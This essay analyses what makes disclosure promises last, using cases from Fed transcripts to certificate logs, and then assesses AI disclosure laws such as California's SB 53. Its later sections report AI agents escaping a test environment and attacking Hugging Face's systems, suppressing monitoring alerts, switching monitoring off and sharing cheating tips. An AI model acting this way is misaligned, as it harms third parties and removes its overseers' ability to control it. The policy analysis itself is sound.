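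Few people with power wanted the union accounts. Union officers had no reason to publicise them, and members seldom had an organised group independent of the officers. Even hostile employers had more effective ways to oppose unions. The disclosure law survived for decades without doing much of what Congress intended, so survival alone is not enough to show that a design works.

Mortgage lending shows how a disclosure rule can gain powerful users after it passes. In 1975 the Senate voted by only 47 to 45 to make banks disclose where they lent money. The first reports omitted borrowers' race and income. In 1977 Congress told regulators reviewing a bank's merger application to consider how well the bank served its local area. Community groups could then use the lending figures to oppose mergers, and in 1989 the Federal Reserve blocked a merger over a bank's poor local record for the first time.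 That year Congress also added race, sex and income to the reports, over the banks' objections.

### Five years late, but almost word for word

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes transcripts of the meetings at which it sets interest rates, though it did not volunteer to do so. According to *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018), staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members of the rate-setting committee, the FOMC, believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, pressed it to become more open, and most members learned that typed copies had survived. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, argued against publication, but the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after five years. In February 1995 it formally extended the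 policy to future meetings.

On paper, the Fed's transcript rule is one of the weaker designs in the table, because the committee that made it can change it. But the Fed risks a stricter rule from Congress if it goes back on its word. The five-year delay probably helps too. Transcripts released during a new chair's first five years cover meetings held before that chair arrived, so stopping their release would mostly protect the chair's predecessors.

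Other kinds of openness at the Fed have been much easier to withdraw. Kevin Warsh became chairman in May 2026 after promising to cut back its communications. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the statement explaining the rate decision shrank from 341 words in April to 132 in June, at his first meeting. It no longer contained hints about future rates. Warsh thinks investors have come to rely too heavily on such hints, and many economists agree. He also asked a task force to look at the Fed's press conferences and published forecasts.

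In November the Fed announced it would vote on rates six times a year from 2028, down from eight. William English, a former Fed official, argued that longer gaps between votes make communication more important, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026).

Warsh kept his word by saying less, but this shows how little protects a disclosure that depends on the chair's preference. The transcripts were still part of the Fed's routine that autumn, when Koroes (2026), in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, reported that Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, had complained that they should appear sooner. Warsh may still want to change them. In a 2014 review for the Bank of England, he recommended transcribing only part of its rate-setting meetings and publishing the transcripts after eight years.

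### What publication did to the meetings

Greenspan had warned Congress that members would stop testing half-formed ideas if they knew the public would read them, leaving "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed's change of policy came as a surprise, so Hansen and colleagues could check whether he was right by comparing what the same 19 members said in the four years before November 1993 and the four years after.

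The meetings became more scripted. When members discussed the state of the economy, they used 53% more numbers and spoke about 10% longer. When they then discussed what to do about interest rates, they also spoke longer, but made fewer separate remarks and asked fewer questions. These averages may overstate the effect of publication, because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed some short interruptions, and because the economy changed over the same years.

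Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members have more to gain from impressing outsiders, so publication should affect them more, whereas a change in the economy should affect everyone. In the discussion of the economy, newer members cited more figures and covered more topics than before, relative to their colleagues, which suggests that they prepared better. In the discussion of rates, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less language associated with disagreement.

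Publication thus appears to have made members both more diligent and more timid. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics other members later took up. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan, which suggests that their remarks had become more informative. Better preparation may therefore have helped the discussion at least as much as lost frankness hurt it. But influence over what others discuss is an indirect measure that cannot show whether the committee set better interest rates.

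Other evidence points to more caution. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used records of what members said as well as how they voted, and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. The Fed's governors, who work in the same building as the chairman, cast 204 of the committee's 373 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only four of 76 over the next 20 years. The heads of the regional Fed banks kept dissenting, so publication can't be the only reason the governors dissented less.

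Some of the debate may have moved out of the meetings. In the week before a meeting, Greenspan used to visit the governors individually to explain which way he was leaning, and no transcript covers those conversations. Publishing a record discloses only what people are still willing to say on it. But private talks don't explain away the change in the meetings themselves, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the heads of the regional banks, who had fewer chances to settle matters in private.

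### Licences that cover only the past

Publishing under an irrevocable licence is one of the few promises that the promiser cannot undo. The Apache licence, which many companies use for open-source software, gives everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to use, change and share the code. A company that regrets the decision can't recall the copies or sue people who follow the terms. That is why developers could fork the last open versions of Elasticsearch and Terraform.

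An open-source promise covers only the code that the company has already released. The licence restricts the people who receive the code, but the copyright owner can publish the next version on other terms. A company normally owns the code its employees write, and many companies ask outside contributors to sign an agreement that lets the company relicense their work. Elastic, MongoDB and HashiCorp all had such agreements, so they didn't need contributors' permission to adopt stricter licences.

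Linux, the operating system behind most of the world's servers, is much harder to close. Thousands of people and companies own parts of its core, and its licence makes anyone who distributes a changed version do so on the same terms. To close the next version, a company would need every owner's consent or would have to rewrite the missing owners' code. Suppose that there were 1,000 owners and that each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them would agree is:

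0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

That is about one in 23,000. But scattered ownership doesn't help if the licence lets people add restrictions. Redis used the BSD licence, which allows anyone to include the code in a product with stricter terms, so outside contributors could not stop the company from doing that.

A licence protects only past versions, which matters more the faster the product ages. A ten-year-old program for converting files may still work, but a search engine needs security fixes, so users of its last open version need someone to maintain it.

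### Certificates that don't work in secret

Certificate Transparency protects future disclosures by making them a condition of doing business. A website's certificate lets a visitor's browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, so a mistake by any one of them can put any website at risk. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Somebody then used one of them to spy on people in Iran.

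Google's engineers responded by designing a system of public logs. It works in four steps:

1. The authority sends the details of a new certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which commits its operator to adding the entry, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority supplies the receipts with the certificate.
4. The visitor's browser checks the receipts and shows a warning if they are missing.

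The logs use a mathematical structure that lets anyone check whether an operator has altered or removed an earlier entry. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never ordered. The browser's check shows only that a certificate is public, so a false one can still do harm until somebody notices it.

Google Chrome began requiring public logging for one type of website certificate in 2015 and for all new ones in 2018. Apple followed later in 2018 and Firefox in 2025. A certificate authority can't quietly stop disclosing, because its customers' websites would stop working properly for most visitors. It would lose those customers within days, even if no regulator investigated.

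The system's hardest test involved Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 the logs helped reveal that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. Google required Symantec to log all its certificates and, after finding further problems, announced in 2017 that Chrome would gradually stop trusting them. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated but could not reach Chrome's users without Google's agreement, and it sold its certificate business that year.

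Market power supported openness in this case because Google had the power and wanted other companies to be open. Google gained safer websites, and the certificate authorities bore most of the cost. The design's weakness is that it depends on the main browser makers' continued interest. If they lost interest, the authorities could go back to issuing certificates in private, and no law would stop them. Logging can also harm website owners by revealing the names of internal systems or unannounced products.

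### Reports that the issuer can stop

Many technology companies publish transparency reports, which count things like government demands for users' data and posts the company has removed. Google has published them since 2010. Its reports on government demands mainly expose governments to criticism, and they help Google reassure its users, so it has had little reason to stop.

Twitter published similar reports from 2012, usually twice a year. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it published a short summary in April 2023 but no full report until September 2024, more than two years after the previous one. It did publish a different set of figures in late 2023, because a new EU law required large platforms to report on how they moderate content. The law allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue.

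The same company, under the same owner, thus let its voluntary report lapse but produced the compulsory one. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two reports required different information and Musk had dismissed many of the staff who might have written either. But the staff shortage affected both reports, and the company still found people to write the one it could not safely skip.

Outside pressure can make a voluntary promise somewhat stronger. The laboratories that followed the Bermuda Principles could not waive their funders' conditions, and they had a reason to comply because they wanted further grants.

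### Did the strong designs face hard tests?

Legislators and companies may accept strict rules mainly when they have little to hide. If so, strict designs will appear to last even if they do nothing. Suppose that 90% of low-stakes promises survive and 40% of high-stakes ones, whatever their design, and that people mostly choose strong designs when the stakes are low:

| Design | Low-stakes promises | High-stakes promises | Overall survival |
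| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 80, of which 72 survive | 20, of which 8 survive | 80% |
| Weak | 20, of which 18 survive | 80, of which 32 survive | 50% |

In this example, the strong designs seem to add 30 percentage points but actually add nothing. Well-known cases are also a poor sample, because people write about the designs that lasted. According to The American Prospect, Fung, Graham and Weil counted 133 disclosure policies of this kind that the US federal government alone adopted between 1996 and 2005. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen policies from the United States and elsewhere, and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or even harmful.

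Low stakes probably explain part of Certificate Transparency's success. Any visitor to a website can see its certificate, so most authorities reveal little new information by logging it. Low stakes may also explain why the Fed's practice of publishing transcripts has outlasted its hints about future rates, since a five-year-old discussion can no longer move markets.

Low stakes are a poor explanation for why securities disclosure law has lasted. Companies have always had a great deal to hide from investors and opposed the law from the start, yet its central duty is still in force. The fight over the Toxics Release Inventory is also good evidence against that explanation, because the agency in charge weakened the rule and then lost. Symantec had its whole certificate business at stake. In each of these cases, somebody with money, votes or control of a market wanted the information and was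 ready to act when it stopped coming.

Mexico's regulator is a counterexample, because its many users could not outvote the governing coalition. A fairer test would cover all 133 federal policies and compare how much each threatened the people who had to disclose with whether it still produces information that anybody uses.

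## Do the new AI disclosure laws have the features that lasted?

The new laws have some of those features. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned AI developers' main disclosure promises into legal duties, so a company can no longer cancel them on its own. But California lets each company write most of the rules it must follow, and the state's largest fine is tiny compared with the revenue of the companies that could face it. US securities law is stronger on almost every count, and Anthropic became fully subject to it when it went public in November 2026. That law protects investors, though, and they don't always need the same information as the public.

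### How California's law works

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in revenue the year before. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, gives such a company five main tasks:

1. It writes and publishes a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it measures dangerous capabilities and uses outside evaluators.
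2. It follows that framework.
3. If it changes the framework materially, it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
4. It publishes a report on each new model no later than the model's release, with a summary of its risk assessments. A system card can serve as the report.
5. It regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

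The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

This design makes several kinds of weakening harder. A company can't narrow its framework silently, and it can't release a model and publish the report three weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The framework can still be vague, because it only has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject.

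Like Labour's freedom of information plan, SB 53 lost strength before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million, excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

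A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. By the condition p × L ≥ G, a $1 million fine deters only breaches that save the company less than that, even if the attorney general is certain to notice them. The embarrassment of losing in court may deter more than the fine does.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires. The framework includes risk tiers for four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in every category, assigning it a tier from one to three and applying the matching safeguards.

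OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier in any category. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI broke the law each time. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied.

OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. OpenAI says the new document explains how its existing practices line up with the law. On this reading, the older assessments already do what the law asks, and the tiers only describe them differently. That could be a fair defence for cyberattacks, but it is much weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk.

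If OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private, its public report would probably be incomplete. SB 53 requires a public summary of the results of any catastrophic risk assessment that a company makes under its framework, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The allegation about the preview may be the weakest of the three, since giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as a release under the law.

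If a court sided with the Midas Project and counted one violation per release, the maximum fine would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, the maximum would be $12 million for 12 violations (3 releases × 4 missing tiers).

No official appears to have taken enforcement action over the missing tiers by early December. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pursued OpenAI over a different matter, the July attack on Hugging Face. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much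 older than SB 53. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, so a court may yet rule on whether the company kept its word.

The missing tiers are poor evidence about the effect of a market lead. One team may have written the framework for regulators while another wrote the system cards, and a rushed challenger could have made the same mistake.

### Do companies promise less when the promise binds them?

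A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write weaker ones. For example, it could replace a promise to test every model for a particular danger with a promise to take a "risk-based approach" to testing, which it could hardly break. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project makes the related complaint that companies write the standards others judge them by.

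OpenAI's two frameworks give this worry some support. When it announced the new one, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If only the new framework binds the company, those extra practices are still voluntary. A prosecutor might argue that SB 53 defines a framework by what it contains, so the older document would count too.

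Vague wording has already helped OpenAI. In February the Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a high cyber risk rating, should have triggered extra safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on the point.

But OpenAI also promises more in parts of the new framework than it did in the old one, because it adds tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation. The most likely reason is the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy both the Code and SB 53, and the Code lists the same four categories and calls for tiers. Companies seem to promise more when a regulator specifies the form of the assessment as well as its subjects, and SB 53 specifies only the subjects.

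Developers have also softened their commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds since SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence against the law, because OpenAI had already reserved the option to match a less careful rival in April 2025, before the law existed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes federal minimum standards for what a framework must contain, with government checks that companies meet them. Companies could still avoid ambitious promises, but their frameworks would have to meet the minimum.

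### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to the California Attorney General, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these events triggered California's disclosure rules.

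SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | No, the harm was far smaller |
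| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, it lost control but nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. Late amendments to SB 53 excluded some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone.

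A later discovery looks closer to the fourth kind. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI also reported this to the state, the public might not find out, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state will publish yearly summaries of the reports from January 2027, without naming the companies.

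In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, although it had opposed the bill before it passed. Constantin describes it as the first major developer to ask for changes. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the agents' use of a German wiki to swap tips on cheating or their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The July attack had already damaged OpenAI's reputation, so a narrow new duty would add little to its burden and would bind its rivals too.

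Bonta's investigation revealed more than SB 53 did. He says in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office and published technical and independent reports. The figure became public because an official with the power to demand documents asked about the incidents.

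### New York, Illinois and Europe

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all combine transparency duties, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A permanent office should help because its staff will be assigned to read the documents, whereas California's attorney general has to do that work alongside his department's other duties.

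Illinois followed with its own law, S.B. 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats it, like the California and New York laws, as a sign of growing agreement that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Having three similar laws gives some protection against repeal, because a company that persuaded one legislature to drop its law would still have to publish under the other two.

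The EU AI Act is stricter as written. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which US developers have been especially reluctant to describe. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

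The Code gives a developer five days to file a first report if its model causes a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. This rule fits the Hugging Face attack far better than California's definition does. But most of the safety documents go to the European Commission. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication would help assess or reduce the risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The companies may have a good defence, since the Act exempts research and testing that takes place before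 a model goes on the market. If that exemption covers these tests, Europe's law has much the same gap as California's, despite its larger fines.

EU law is also harder to change than a state's, because a proposal usually needs approval from both the European Parliament and the member states' governments. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the same Act before they had taken effect.

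### Could Congress override the states?

Congress could weaken all three state laws with a single law, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict or where Congress says so. The federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI, according to CSIS. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

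The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would override new state laws on matters such as outside audits and incident reports, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. An earlier draft of nearly 300 pages had a blanket override, but the sponsors narrowed it to three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

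The federal bill would add independent audits and an official who could stop a model, both of which California lacks. But if Congress took over incident reporting and a later Congress weakened the requirement, states could no longer fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that a federal law should displace state laws only on the functions it regulates, and only if it first meets strong minimum conditions.

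Developers want a single federal system too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for "harmonized legal frameworks" and says private companies should not make these decisions alone. Anthropic circulated a bill that would also override some state laws. After Politico published it in October, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough". A company can have good reasons to prefer one national rule to several state ones, so supporting an override doesn't show that it wants to disclose less. The contents of the federal rule matter more. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the session ends in January 2027.

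### What Anthropic told its investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC that includes audited accounts, the main risks to the business, senior executives' pay and the company's dealings with insiders. If the statement contains an important falsehood, or leaves out something investors needed to know, people who bought the shares can sue. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, whereas SB 53 excuses a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

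Anthropic faced this liability when it disclosed in its amended filing of 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its shares began trading nine days later. The company's safety policy covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones, so it could rely on expectations about future models.

Securities law may not fully explain this, because METR had published its finding about the early warning threshold five days before, and Anthropic might have responded even if it had not been selling shares. But the finding and the share sale together would have made silence much riskier, since people were more likely to notice an omission and any investor who later lost money could have cited the finding.

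Going public did not force Anthropic to release the evidence it had removed from METR's assessment. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. An escaped agent that did $5 million of damage to strangers could be a serious safety incident without affecting the finances of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

The same law could require OpenAI to disclose some of the information in documents it once offered to share, before it withdrew the offer. If OpenAI goes public, it will have to disclose most dealings worth more than $120,000 in which its directors, executives or their close relatives have a material interest, and describe its policy for approving such dealings. People sought much the same information in 2023 when they asked for its conflict-of-interest policy.

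### How the regimes score

The table shows how the enacted laws score on the five features of a durable promise. Illinois's law would score like California's on revocation and, for safety frameworks, on automatic release.

| Regime | Who can revoke it | Who judges compliance | What the public gets automatically | Largest penalty | Who defends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | The legislature or Congress | The attorney general and courts | Frameworks and model reports | $1 million per violation | Advocacy groups, some developers |
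| New York, RAISE Act | The legislature or Congress | A state office, the attorney general and courts | Safety frameworks | $3 million for a repeat violation | Advocacy groups |
| EU AI Act and Code | The EU's legislators | The Commission and courts | A summary of training data, and sometimes of safety documents | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission, copyright holders |
| US securities law | Congress, though the SEC can narrow it | Auditors, the SEC and courts | Accounts and major business risks | Large fines, investor lawsuits, sometimes prison | Large investors, stock exchanges |

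The AI laws do best on automatic release. Their lack of a rich and organised group that needs the documents (the last column) is a greater weakness than the small fines, because legislators can raise a fine after a scandal but can't easily create such a group. SB 53's official sponsors were three advocacy groups: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Insurers, and businesses that build products on AI models, could become stronger defenders if they came to rely on model reports, as community groups came to rely on mortgage data, but there is little sign of that yet.

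### Costs, secrets and box-ticking

Opponents of these laws object first to the cost of complying with many different ones. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that bills such as those in California and New York may be unconstitutional because the costs they impose far outside the state outweigh the local benefits. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* also includes both states' laws in its case against "misguided mandates". In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares differing state rules to the many tolls that once slowed shipping on the Rhine.

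The burden of SB 53 alone does not seem excessive. Its main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and most of those already publish frameworks and system cards. The objection is stronger when several laws apply at once. After a single incident, a developer might have to apply three definitions and meet deadlines of 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and five days in Europe, just when its engineers are busiest. States could ease this burden by accepting one another's reports, without reducing what developers must disclose.

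A more serious objection is that a detailed account of how a model escaped could help somebody repeat the attack. To address this, SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and lets companies redact public documents to protect security or trade secrets. A company must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could check whether the reason was genuine. But the company initially decides what to redact, and outsiders will seldom know enough to challenge its decision.

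Critics also fear that companies will produce paperwork that changes nothing. In a critique of one proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that there are no agreed ways to measure dangers such as loss of control. It adds that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's new framework could be such paperwork if its staff wrote it for regulators and kept using the old one.

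Supporters reply that rules have to start somewhere. The American Enterprise Institute, which is usually sceptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and says California must get better at evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Its writers know the field well, but some contributors have a stake in it. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

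Even a document written only to satisfy a regulator can be useful to a critic. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit with no power to demand anything from OpenAI, could still compare the published framework with three system cards and name the missing tiers.
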